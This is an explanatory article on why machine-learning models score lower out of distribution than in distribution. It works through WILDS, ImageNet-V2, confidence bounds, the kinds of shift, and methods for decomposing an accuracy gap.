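# In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy: what a large gap means for deploying a learned model

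## Why a model has two accuracies

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs into species, online comments into toxic and harmless, or pieces of tissue into tumour and normal. To build one with machine learning, developers collect many inputs with the correct answer for each, called a label, and a training algorithm adjusts the classifier, or model, until its answers agree with most of the labels. The usual measure of a model is its accuracy, the share of inputs it labels correctly. Accuracy can be high on inputs from one source and low on inputs from another.

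*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of ten datasets for studying this problem, includes a medical dataset called Camelyon17-WILDS. It contains about 450,000 patches, small square images cut from 50 microscope slides of lymph-node tissue from breast cancer patients. Five hospitals in the Netherlands supplied ten slides each. Pathologists outlined the tumours on the slides, and the model must decide whether the centre of a patch contains any tumour tissue. The researchers trained image classifiers on 302,436 patches from three of the hospitals. Over ten training runs, whose results varied a good deal, the classifiers averaged 93.2% accuracy on 33,560 other patches from the same three hospitals and 70.3% on 85,054 patches from a hospital that had supplied no training data.

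A distribution is the population or process that inputs and their correct answers come from. Here it includes the patients, laboratories and scanners of certain hospitals, and the pathologists who mark the slides. A domain is one source of data, such as a hospital, a camera, a country or a year. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of correct answers on held-out data (data not used in training) from the same distribution as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the same share on data from a different distribution. The gap is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy, in percentage points. For the tumour classifier it is 93.2 − 70.3 = 22.9 points.

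The accuracy figures make the drop look milder than it is. The error rate rises from 6.8% to 29.7%, more than four times as high. On the new hospital's 85,054 patches, that means about 25,300 mistakes, compared with about 5,800 at the ID error rate. Half the patches in each test set contain tumour, so random guessing would score 50%. The models score 43.2 points above that at the old hospitals and 20.3 points above it at the new one.

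The size of a gap also depends on which new distribution one picks. Koh and colleagues chose the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive. At the remaining hospital, whose patches they used for tuning, the same models scored 84.9%, a gap of only 8.3 points.

### What a held-out test certifies

A program that only stored every training patch with its label would score 100% on those patches and do no better than chance on the rest. To catch this, developers usually shuffle their data, train on one part and test on the other. Shuffling makes the two parts alike. The Stanford AI Lab, in its introduction to WILDS, describes this similarity as one of the most common assumptions in machine learning, and says it often fails once a system is in use.

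Where the assumption holds, a held-out test is very informative, and an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 puts a number on how informative. Call the model's accuracy on the whole distribution *a*, and its measured accuracy on *n* test examples *â*. Nobody can observe *a* directly, any more than one can know the average height of a large population without measuring everyone, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* puts it. The derivation in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) starts by fixing the model. Each test example is then a draw that comes out 1 (right) or 0 (wrong), with average *a*. If the draws are independent of one another, then for any margin *t*

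Pr(|*â* − *a*| ≥ *t*) ≤ 2 · exp(−2*nt*²).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives the margin that holds with 95% probability, *t* = √(ln 40 / (2*n*)). For 10,000 examples this is √(3.689 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136, or about 1.4 points either way. A score of 93.2% on 10,000 fresh examples would put the true accuracy between 91.8% and 94.6%. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

The inequality holds for any model and any distribution, so it gives a conservative margin. Dive into Deep Learning also uses a normal approximation, which gives a margin of 1 point for 10,000 examples when accuracy is near 50%, the worst case. At 93.2% accuracy, the margin is about half a point.

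All of this depends on conditions that are easy to break, including that the model is fixed before anyone looks at the test data. Hardt and Recht warn in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) that reusing a test set invalidates the guarantee. If developers keep the model with the best test score, that score will tend to be too high, sometimes by a lot. Even if twenty models are fixed in advance, a margin that covers all of them at once must be wider, 1.8 points instead of 1.4 for 10,000 examples.

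The examples also have to be a fresh, independent sample of the cases one cares about, and the ID patches of Camelyon17-WILDS fall short of that. They come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, and neighbouring patches overlap. The 93.2% therefore describes further patches from slides that had already supplied training data, and it probably overstates how the models would do on a new patient at the same three hospitals. Koh and colleagues use these patches only as a validation set, on the grounds that nobody in practice has labels for a random part of a slide and lacks them for the rest. (What to use as the ID comparison is a problem in its own right.)

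Another condition is that the test examples come from the distribution on which the model will work. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a start-up that wanted a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Blood from healthy men was harder to get than blood from patients, so the company used samples from university students as its healthy comparison. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly, because they also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and many other ways unrelated to the disease. A held-out test on those samples would have shown near-perfect accuracy, which would have been correct for a population of sick older men and healthy students, but no clinic has such a population.

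### What is left of the guarantee at a new hospital

Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the one on which people test or use the model. In Hoeffding's inequality, *a* is the accuracy on whatever distribution supplied the test examples. The model's true accuracy at the new hospital is a separate number that does not appear in the formula, and more data from the old hospitals does not help estimate it. A million independent test patches from those hospitals would shrink the margin to 0.14 points, but only around the accuracy at the three training hospitals.

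Without some assumption about how the two distributions are related, no guarantee about out-of-distribution accuracy is possible. Dive into Deep Learning gives an extreme example in which the pictures stay the same but every cat is now labeled a dog and every dog a cat. A model with 93.2% accuracy would fall to 6.8%, and inspecting the new pictures could not reveal the change.

One can say more if one knows how far apart the distributions are. A standard measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions *P* and *Q* give to the same event:

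TV(*P*, *Q*) = max over events *A* of |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|.

It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap. Let *P* and *Q* describe inputs together with their labels at the old and new hospitals. One of the events *A* is "the model labels this example correctly". Its probability under *P* is the ID accuracy and its probability under *Q* is the OOD accuracy, so the difference between the two cannot exceed the maximum:

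|ID accuracy − OOD accuracy| ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*).

Sampling error aside, the 22.9-point gap therefore implies that the two distributions are at least 0.229 apart. But the bound is close to useless for predicting OOD accuracy. If the distance were 0.5, a model with 93.2% ID accuracy could have an OOD accuracy anywhere from 43.2%, worse than a coin flip, to 100%.

Both ends of that range can occur. Suppose half of the new hospital's patches are of kinds that the old hospitals also produce, and the other half have a purple tint that no training slide had. The distance is then 0.5. At the old hospitals, the model got 6.8 of every 100 patches wrong. If all 6.8 of those errors fall among the 50 familiar patches in every 100 at the new hospital, and the model also gets every tinted patch wrong, its accuracy is 43.2%. If it gets every familiar and tinted patch right, its accuracy is 100%. For real images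 the distance is likely to be well above 0.5, since a different stain or scanner affects almost every patch, and at a distance of 1 the bound allows any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

Theorists have found more useful bounds. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009) object that total variation distance can't be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and that it counts differences between domains that could never lead a given family of classifiers into error. They replace it with a distance that counts only the differences those classifiers can detect. One can approximate this distance without labels by training a classifier to tell examples of one domain from examples of the other. But their bound also includes the combined error, over both domains, of the best single classifier in the family. If no classifier in the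 family does well at both the old and the new hospital, that term is large and the bound is too loose to be useful. Estimating the term takes labelled data from the new hospital, which could be used to test the model directly, so the bound doesn't remove the need to measure the gap.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the relation between input and correct answer stays the same. For example, laboratories stain tissue with dyes, and one hospital's slides may come out pinker than another's, but the colour doesn't change whether the tissue is a tumour. Earlier work cited by Koh and colleagues points to staining as the main source of variation between hospitals in data like theirs, so covariate shift probably accounts for a good part of the 22.9 points. *The Likelihood Encoder for Lossy Source Compression* (2014) lists a basic property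 of total variation distance that applies here: under covariate shift, the distance between the two distributions of inputs and labels together equals the distance between the distributions of inputs alone. Labels are therefore not needed to calculate this distance, although they are still needed to measure accuracy.

Label shift is a change in how frequent the correct answers are, while the inputs typical of each answer stay the same. It is natural to assume label shift when the answer causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, and the disease becomes more or less common. Suppose a tumour classifier gets 90% of tumour patches and 96.4% of normal patches right. If half the patches contain tumour, its accuracy is 93.2%. At a screening clinic where only 5% of patches do, its accuracy is 0.05 × 90 + 0.95 × 96.4 = 96.1%. Accuracy rises by almost three points, although the classifier is no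 better at recognising either kind of tissue. Label shift cannot explain any of the gap in Camelyon17-WILDS, because Koh and colleagues kept the numbers of tumour and normal patches equal in every part of the data.

With concept shift, the relation between the input and the correct answer changes. Dive into Deep Learning gives the diagnostic criteria for mental illness as an example. After the criteria are revised, a patient with the same symptoms can have a different correct diagnosis, and a model that reproduces the old criteria perfectly is then wrong about that patient. Correcting for this requires new labels.

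Real shifts tend to combine several kinds of change. Moving a model to another hospital can change the stain, the patients' ages and the pathologists' habits at once.

### New domains and changed proportions

Shifts also differ in whether the training data contained the test domains. Koh and colleagues describe a training distribution as a weighted mixture of domains. In what they call subpopulation shift, every domain in the test data also occurs in the training data and only the weights change, while in domain generalization the test domains are new.

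Suppose the tumour models scored 96%, 94% and 89.6% at the three training hospitals, which average 93.2% if each hospital supplies a third of the patches. If the weakest hospital instead supplies 80% of the patches and the others 10% each, the accuracy falls to 0.1 × 96 + 0.1 × 94 + 0.8 × 89.6 = 90.7%. As long as the patches within each hospital stay the same, changing the proportions cannot push the accuracy below 89.6%. This is why people who expect the proportions to change look at worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup or domain where the model does worst. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of toxicity classifiers, which do well on online comments on average but are liable to flag harmless comments that mention Black people.

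A new hospital had a weight of zero in training. Its accuracy can't be calculated by averaging the other three, and it can be far below all of them, as 70.3% is here. Some tasks combine both problems. In the WILDS satellite-image task, models learn to recognise types of land use from pictures taken before 2013 and are tested on pictures from 2016 or later. The test pictures cover the same world regions as the training pictures, and models are judged by their accuracy in the region where they do worst.

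## Measuring the gap

The 22.9-point gap in Camelyon17-WILDS is the difference in the same models' accuracy on two different sets of patches. The models may do worse at the new hospital because they were trained on patches from other hospitals, but the new hospital's patches may also be harder for any model, including one trained there. The gap combines both effects, which call for different remedies.

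### Difficulty and shift

Telling them apart takes one more score, from a model that learned from the new distribution. It helps to name each score by where the training and test data come from. Train-to-train is the usual ID accuracy and train-to-test is the usual OOD accuracy. Test-to-test is the accuracy of a model trained on the test distribution and tested on fresh examples from it. Adding and subtracting the test-to-test score leaves the gap unchanged:

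train-to-train − train-to-test = (train-to-train − test-to-test) + (test-to-test − train-to-test).

The left-hand bracket measures how much harder the new data are, even for a model trained on them. The right-hand bracket measures how much accuracy the model loses because it was trained on different data, which is the harm done by the shift.

Suppose a model scores 90% at the hospitals where it was trained and 70% at a new one. The new hospital then trains its own model on the same number of its own images, and that model scores 74%. Of the 20-point gap, 90 − 74 = 16 points come from the new hospital's images being harder and 74 − 70 = 4 points come from the shift. Labelling thousands of local images would raise accuracy there by about 4 points, and a better scanner might raise it more. If the hospital's own model scores 92% instead, its images are 2 points easier, the shift accounts for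 a loss of 22 points, and local training data could recover those 22 points. A shift can do harm even when the gap is zero. If a model scores 90% in both places but a locally trained one would score 97%, the shift causes a 7-point loss that the easier images hide.

*Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) makes the same distinction for language models, calling the usual gap the source drop and the right-hand bracket the target drop. It examined more than 14,000 domain shifts across seven tasks and found that a large source drop often came from moving to a harder domain.

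How difficult an example is depends on the kind of model and the amount of training data. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, measured the difficulty of each picture for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained several copies of a network, averaged the copies' predictions, and gave a picture a high "confusion score" if the average was spread over many classes. Networks that scored 83% on the original test set scored 71%, 69% and 57% on three other collections with the same classes, and most of the drop came from pictures with high confusion scores. The method needs no labels, but it cannot replace the test-to-test score. A picture may confuse the networks because it is blurred or because the training data contained nothing like it. In the second case, the confusion is itself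 harm from the shift.

### Five ways to get an ID score

The wheat task in WILDS shows what choosing an ID score involves. Models have to find wheat heads, the spikes that carry the grain, in photographs taken from above a field. The 2,943 training photographs come from Europe and the 1,434 test photographs from Australia and North America. Each photograph belongs to a session, which is one combination of place, time and camera. A photograph's accuracy is the number of heads found, divided by the sum of heads found, heads missed and false finds. The final score is an average over sessions.

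Koh and colleagues describe five settings for the ID score. Test-to-test is the cleanest, because only the training data differ between the ID and OOD scores. But a fair comparison needs as much training data from the new distribution as from the old one. For wheat, the whole test set is less than half the size of the training set. Koh and colleagues do not use this setting for any of their datasets.

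Their substitute, mixed-to-test, is to train on a mixture of old and new data, keep the total amount of training data constant, and test on new data only. For wheat, they moved half the photographs from every test session into the training set, replacing photographs already there, and tested on the other half. This still requires labelled data from the test domains, and it may make the ID score too low because the model has to learn both distributions at once. But it does show whether a single model can perform well on both.

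The train-to-train comparison takes almost no extra work because both scores come from the same model, but it does not control for differences in difficulty between domains. This limitation matters less when there are many domains and the training domains are chosen at random. The WILDS wildlife task has 323 cameras and the code-completion task has 8,421 software repositories, so the held-out ones should be about as hard as the rest.

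The "average" setting applies when the proportions of known groups change. It uses accuracy over all examples as the ID score and accuracy on the worst group as the OOD score. This avoids training a separate model for every small group, but a group can also have the lowest accuracy because its examples are harder.

For a random split, researchers shuffle the data from all domains together before dividing them into training and test sets. This is easy to do, but the test set then mixes old and new domains, so its difficulty again differs from the OOD test's. Koh and colleagues use a random split for their molecule task, to match earlier work, but think it makes the gap too small because the ID test is partly an OOD test: many molecules in the shuffled test set have a core structure that no training molecule shares.

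The table gives a selection of their results for ordinary training.

| Task and shift | Score (%) | ID setting | ID | OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour patches, new hospital | accuracy | train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
| Code completion, new repositories | accuracy on method and class names | train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |
| Wheat heads, new continents | accuracy averaged over sessions | mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
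| Land use from satellites, later years | accuracy in the worst region | mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| Cell images, new laboratory batches | accuracy | mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| Toxic comments, demographic groups | accuracy overall (ID), in worst group (OOD) | average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| Product reviews, new users | accuracy overall (ID), for the 10th-percentile user (OOD) | average | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |
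| Molecules, new core structures | average precision, a measure of ranking | random split | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |

The gaps in the last column can't be used to rank the shifts by harm, because they were measured differently. The 36.2 points for toxic comments are the difference between an average and a minimum, and the 9.9 points for cell images come from a comparison on the same test images. All the gaps are also slightly too small, because Koh and colleagues tuned their models for OOD accuracy and used the same settings for the ID scores.

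For wheat, the choice of setting roughly halves the gap. Models trained on the European photographs scored 77.1% on held-out European photographs and 51.2% on the full test set, a train-to-train gap of 25.9 points. On the half of the test set that remained for the mixed-to-test comparison, they scored 49.6%. With the mixed-to-test score in place of test-to-test, the identity becomes

77.1 − 49.6 = (77.1 − 63.3) + (63.3 − 49.6) = 13.8 + 13.7.

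About half the drop for wheat therefore seems to come from a harder test set. This only partly fits what Koh and colleagues say of their mixed-to-test results as a whole, that the low OOD scores are not due to harder test sets.

The share of the error that comes from the shift also varies from field to field. In one Arizona session, the European models scored 16.0%, and even models trained on photographs from that session reached only 34.7%. The photographs have harsh contrast, and leaves hide some of the heads. In a Kansas session, the same two scores were 48.9% and 73.3%, so the shift lowered the score by about 24 points. In Saskatchewan, they were 77.1% and 78.3%, a drop of about one point.

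### The ImageNet-V2 case

One well-known gap appeared on a test set designed to avoid a shift. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers had used for most of a decade to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set, ImageNet-V2, by repeating the original procedure. They took 10,000 photographs from the same website, Flickr, with similar upload dates, and gave online workers the same kind of labelling task. Models' accuracy was roughly 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, and the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

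Chance could not explain this, since the margin of error for 10,000 images is at most about a point. A more worrying possibility was that researchers had spent years tuning their models to the old test images, so that the old scores were too high. In that case the newest models, which came after the most tuning, should have had the most inflated scores, and progress on the old images should have brought less and less progress on the new ones. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. Across their models,

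new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

A model with 60% accuracy on the original test set gets about 46.4% on the new one, a drop of 13.6 points. A model with 80% gets about 68.6%, a drop of 11.4 points. Better models lost less accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with overfitting that grows as models improve. Recht and colleagues concede that this argument would not detect overfitting that inflated every model's original score by the same amount.

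Recht and colleagues suspected the choice of images instead. Workers see a photograph with a class name and say whether the two match, and the share who say yes is the photograph's selection frequency. The researchers had chosen photographs for ImageNet-V2 so that their selection frequencies matched those of the original images. From the same pool, they also built two sets with higher selection frequencies. In one, every photograph had a frequency of at least 70%, and average accuracy was only 3.2 points lower than on the original test set. The other contained the photographs with the highest frequencies, and average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original. Average accuracy varied by 14 points across the three sets, even though the researchers had checked them all by hand and removed wrong labels.

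Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found a flaw in the matching. Only about ten workers had judged each photograph, so the measured frequencies were noisy. They compare the problem to matching fair coins with rigged coins that always land heads. If every coin is flipped ten times, about one in a thousand fair coins will land heads every time. Those coins' results match the rigged coins' results, but if flipped again, they will land tails half the time. Flickr's raw search results contain many unclear photographs, so if seven out of ten workers accept one, the share of all workers who would accept it is probably below 70%. An original ImageNet photograph with the same count has already passed a quality filter, so its true share is more likely to be above 70%. Matching the two on their counts therefore produces a harder test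 set.

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the size of the effect with a simple model. If *n* workers judge each photograph, the frequencies in the new test set follow a mixture:

*n*/(*n* + *c*) × (original distribution) + *c*/(*n* + *c*) × (unfiltered pool),

where *c* depends on how the true frequencies are spread. With *c* = 4, as in their illustration, ten workers give a set that is 71% like the original and 29% like the raw pool. Forty workers bring the raw share down to 9%, and no finite number removes it.

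They then had 40 workers judge each photograph. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After weighting the new images to match the old ones and correcting for the remaining noise, they estimated that only 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop were still unexplained, give or take 1.5. The other 8.1 points came from harder photographs. In terms of the identity, most of the apparent failure to generalize was difficulty that the people who built the test set had introduced by accident.

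Labels probably also account for some of the drop, but it is unclear how much. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) tested 315 models and accepted any correct label for photographs that show several objects. This reduced the drop from between 6 and 14 points to between 0 and 11. They estimated that about 48% of the photographs in ImageNet-V2 show several objects, compared with 16% in the original set. But the labels for the two sets came from different annotation projects. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the original images more exhaustively and found several valid labels on 33.3% of them. If the original set was missing many valid labels, Anzaku and colleagues underestimated the gap.

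Volkov and colleagues also looked at images on which two unrelated models agreed, and counted how often the label contradicted both. This happened for 4.74% of the original images and 11.15% of those in ImageNet-V2. They interpreted the difference as at least 436 extra wrong labels among ImageNet-V2's 10,000 images. Some of these images may have two right answers, since the team's corrected labels for the original images allow several answers and ImageNet-V2 gives only one. None of these figures can be added to the 8.1 points, because workers also tend to reject photographs that are crowded or wrongly labelled.

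Wrong labels distort a measured gap more when researchers pick out a hard subset. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) screened ImageNet-V2 for images that models were likely to get wrong. On one of the resulting subsets, 36 models averaged 23% accuracy, compared with 72% on the full set, and 49% of their errors on that subset were on mislabeled images. A shifted test set built from cases that models get wrong therefore needs a human check of its labels before the gap is computed.

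### Choosing the shifted data

Researchers can create a synthetic shift by adding noise or blur to test images, or by pasting objects onto new backgrounds. This isolates one cause, and the correct answers are still known. But Koh and colleagues cite evidence that robustness to such changes does not necessarily carry over to natural shifts, such as a move to a new dataset. One method that helped on a standard image dataset consistently hurt performance on satellite images. Natural shifts are closer to real use, but they change several things at once, so a drop in accuracy is harder to explain.

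Published natural shifts are not a random sample either. Koh and colleagues chose datasets for WILDS because the drops in accuracy were large. They also examined real shifts that made no appreciable difference, including object recognition for self-driving cars in new locations, and left them out. The table above therefore can't be used to estimate the size of a typical gap.

A third option is to divide existing data in a new way. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, did this with about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes, for models that predict where road users will go next. One function describes each scene, for example by how dangerous it is for the car making the predictions, and another decides which scenes to hold out, such as the most dangerous 15%. The recording format stays the same. The researchers made three such splits, based on danger, road layout, and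 the number of irrelevant road users, whom they also removed from the held-out scenes.

The error is the distance in metres between the predicted and actual final positions, using the best of six predictions. With a random split, which serves as a check that holding out scenes is not a problem in itself, the error rose by an average of 0.6% from familiar to held-out scenes. With the three controlled splits, it rose by 21%, 11% and 13%.

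Holding out the most dangerous scenes changes the difficulty along with the distribution. Navarro and colleagues did not train models on the held-out scenes, but they included a naive model with no information about the map or other road users, whose error gives a rough idea of difficulty. In the road-layout split, the held-out scenes were mostly simple, straight roads. They were probably easier, since the naive model's error fell by 5% on them, but the errors of the four full models still rose by between 8% and 37%.

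The same study shows why a small gap doesn't mean a model is good. When the researchers held out the dangerous scenes, the naive model's error rose by only 3%, from 10.96 to 11.29 metres. The error of Wayformer, a much better model, rose by 11%, from 2.11 to 2.36 metres, but was still about a fifth of the naive model's error on the unfamiliar scenes.

### Leaving one domain out

When data come from several domains, such as hospitals or cameras, a team can train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until each domain has been left out once. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports this test on seven image collections. One of them, PACS, shows seven kinds of object in four styles. Models tested on a style absent from their training data scored 97.8% on photographs, 88.1% on paintings, 79.1% on sketches and 78.0% on cartoons. The average,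 85.7%, doesn't describe any of the four styles very well. Each score also comes from a different model, and the model a team finally deploys is yet another one, trained on all the domains and therefore not tested on a left-out domain.

Developers make many choices besides the training data, such as how fast the model learns and when to stop training. If they use the test domain to make these choices, it is no longer new to the model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept this as valid benchmarking, and they describe two alternatives that use only the training domains. Developers can set aside some examples from each training domain, which works if the new domain resembles the old ones. Or they can leave out each training domain in turn and choose the settings that do best on average on the domains left out.

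A team with data from five hospitals can leave hospitals out both to choose settings and to test the final model. It sets one hospital aside, chooses settings by leaving out each of the other four in turn, retrains on all four, and tests once on the one set aside. With 20 candidate settings, this takes 4 × 20 + 1 = 81 training runs, or 405 if the team repeats this with each hospital as the final test.

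Koh and colleagues instead use a separate validation domain that appears in neither the training set nor the test set. The score on this domain can't replace the final test. Their wheat models scored 68.6% on the validation photographs, which came from Asia and Africa, but 51.2% on the test photographs.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured how much accuracy rises when settings are chosen using the test domain, which the evaluation is supposed to forbid. On three domains of the NICO++ dataset, choosing settings separately for each test domain raised average accuracy from 74.3% to 75.5%. When one choice had to serve all three domains, the advantage fell from 1.26 to 0.72 points. Published methods often differ by no more than these gains. On PACS, for example, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ordinary training beat the best earlier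 result by 1.2 points.

A model can also pick up information about a test domain before fine-tuning, because most image classifiers start from networks pretrained on ImageNet. On a dataset of everyday objects, Yu and colleagues got 65.5% accuracy on unseen domains when they retrained the whole network, and 67.9% when they retrained only its last layer. Much of this accuracy evidently came from pretraining on ImageNet, whose photographs resemble some of the supposedly new domains.

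### Why the number of domains matters most

Suppose a team tests one model at five hospitals that supplied no training data, with 1,000 images from each, and the model gets 70%, 82%, 88%, 91% and 94% right. The mean is 85%. If the team treats the 5,000 images as one sample, the margin of error is about 1 point, but that margin applies only to further images from these five hospitals. To estimate accuracy at hospitals in general, the team has to treat the hospitals as the sample, which leaves it with five observations.

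The scores differ from their mean by −15, −3, 3, 6 and 9 points. The squares add up to 360, so the standard deviation is √(360/4) ≈ 9.5 points. For five observations, the 95% multiplier from Student's *t* distribution is 2.776, and the margin for the mean is

2.776 × 9.49 / √5 ≈ 11.8 points.

The average over all such hospitals could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 97%.

A sixth hospital that is thinking of using the model will care more about its own score than about the average. A prediction interval, which is meant to contain one further observation, has to allow for the spread between hospitals as well as the uncertainty in the mean:

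2.776 × 9.49 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 28.8 points.

This gives a range from 56% to an impossible 114%. The formula assumes a bell curve, which fits percentages near 100 poorly. Doing the same calculation on the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and converting back gives 41% to 98%. Both ranges are so wide that the team knows very little about how accurate the model will be at the sixth hospital.

More images would hardly help. With *k* hospitals and *n* images from each, the variance of the mean is roughly

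(variance between hospitals + sampling variance of one image / *n*) / *k*.

In the example, sampling contributes about 1.2 to the observed variance of 90, and real differences between hospitals contribute the rest. A million images from each hospital would shrink the margin of error for the mean only from 11.8 to 11.7 points, while five more hospitals with the same spread would shrink it to 6.8. The prediction interval narrows more slowly, to about 20 points on either side with 20 hospitals, and it cannot go below about 18.6 if hospitals differ this much.

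These intervals rest on the assumption that the hospitals are independent draws from the population where the model will work. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call such a population of domains a "meta-distribution". Hospitals that volunteer for a study, or that all bought the same scanner, are not a random draw. When the five scores come from leaving one hospital out at a time, they are not fully independent either, because the models share most of their training data. A single test hospital, as in Camelyon17-WILDS, provides no estimate of the spread.

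For the wheat data, Koh and colleagues report an OOD accuracy of 49.6% with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, which measures variation between training runs. Accuracy varies much more between the 21 test sessions, from 16.0% to 77.1%, with a standard deviation of about 17 points. This gives a margin of 7.7 points for the mean and a prediction interval of about 36 points either way for a new session. The harm from the shift can be estimated more precisely, because subtracting two scores from the same session cancels much of the effect of that session's difficulty. It averages 13.7 points, with a margin of 3.8. These margins are probably too narrow, since a single Australian university supplied 11 of the 21 sessions.

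## Finding the cause of a gap

Gaps of almost equal size can have different causes. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict whether people earn at least $50,000 a year from nine census variables, including education, occupation and working hours. A model trained in California lost 10.3 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico. Another, trained mostly on young Californians, lost 11.2 points on a sample of mostly older ones. Liu and colleagues attributed 89% of the first drop, and none of the second, to a change in the relation between the variables and income. People with the same education, job and hours have different chances of earning $50,000 in California and Puerto Rico, so more Californian data would do little to improve accuracy in Puerto Rico. In the second case, more data on older Californians should help.

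### Splitting a drop in two

Suppose a hospital's cases come in two kinds, and a model gets 96% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones right. At the old hospital 90% of cases are easy, so accuracy is 0.9 × 96 + 0.1 × 70 = 93.4%. At a new hospital only 40% are easy, and accuracy is 71%. To see what the new mix alone would have done, keep the old accuracies and change only the proportions: 0.4 × 96 + 0.6 × 70 = 80.4%. The 22.4-point gap then splits into

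93.4 − 71.0 = (93.4 − 80.4) + (80.4 − 71.0) = 13.0 + 9.4.

The changed mix of easy and hard cases explains 13.0 points of the gap. The other 9.4 points arise because the model does worse within each category. If "easy" and "hard" capture everything relevant about the inputs, the relation between input and correct answer must have changed (concept shift), perhaps because the new hospital's pathologists count borderline growths as tumours. If the two categories are too coarse, some of the 9.4 points may come from differences within them, such as hard cases that are harder than before.

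The split also depends on which change comes first. Say the model gets 92% of easy cases and 57% of hard cases right at the new hospital, which gives the observed 0.4 × 92 + 0.6 × 57 = 71%. With these accuracies and the old mix, it would score 88.5%. If the relation changes first, it accounts for only 4.9 points of the drop, and the changed mix accounts for 17.5. The two orders give different splits because the model lost more accuracy on hard cases, which are much more common at the new hospital.

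Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the accuracies on a third mix, which favours cases that are common in both places. If a kind of case makes up a share *p* of the old data and *q* of the new, its share of this "shared distribution" is proportional to *pq*/(*p* + *q*). In the example, that gives 0.277 for easy cases and 0.086 for hard ones, or 76% and 24% after scaling. On the shared mix the old accuracies average 89.85% and the new ones 83.73%. The drop now has three steps:

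- from 93.4% to 89.85%, as the mix moves from old to shared
- from 89.85% to 83.73%, as the relation changes
- from 83.73% to 71%, as the mix moves from shared to new.

The mix accounts for 16.3 points and the relation for 6.1. With the same data, the estimated loss due to the changed relation is 9.4, 4.9 or 6.1 points, depending on the mix used for the comparison. A team can use this split to decide what to try next, but should say how it made the comparison.

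### Finding comparable cases

Real inputs are not labeled easy or hard, so Cai and colleagues train a second model, a domain classifier, to estimate from the input alone whether an example comes from the old or the new data. Examples that the classifier cannot confidently assign to either dataset are the ones that can be compared across the two. If the datasets are the same size, each old example is weighted by its estimated probability of being new, and each new example by its estimated probability of being old. In the example above, an easy case has a 31% chance of coming from the new hospital, and a hard case has an 86% chance. Weighting the old hospital's 90 easy and 10 hard cases by these probabilities gives the 76-to-24 mix again.

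The method needs labelled examples from the new site, but only enough to measure accuracy, far fewer than it takes to train a model. It also works with other descriptions of a case in place of the full input. For example, using the correct answer as the description makes it a test for label shift.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on models that use census data to predict whether a person has a job. They created the shifts themselves, so they knew what the method should find. The table shows how many points of accuracy the method assigned to each step and the effect of the remedy that each result suggested.

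| Shift | Old mix to shared | Changed relation | Shared mix to new | Remedy | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland, with education left out of the data | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 | Add education | 61% to 70% |
| Trained only on people up to age 25, tested on everyone | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Collect data from all ages | 66% to 73% |
| Trained on too many people up to age 25, tested on everyone | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight the existing data | 69% to 80% |

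The method identified the right cause each time, with standard errors of around a point or less. But a team cannot predict from the size of a term how much accuracy a remedy will recover. Reweighting gained 11 points after a drop of 7.5, while collecting data from all ages gained 7 after a drop of more than 17.

The decomposition can also explain why a remedy failed. Domain-adversarial training pushes a network to represent images so that old and new ones are hard to tell apart. On the WILDS satellite images, it did no better on the new data than ordinary training. Cai and colleagues found that an ordinary network lost 7.4 points, almost all because the mix of image features had changed. The domain-adversarial network lost 7.0 points, 5.3 of them because the relation between features and answers had changed. It represented old and new images more similarly, but images with similar representations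 often needed different answers.

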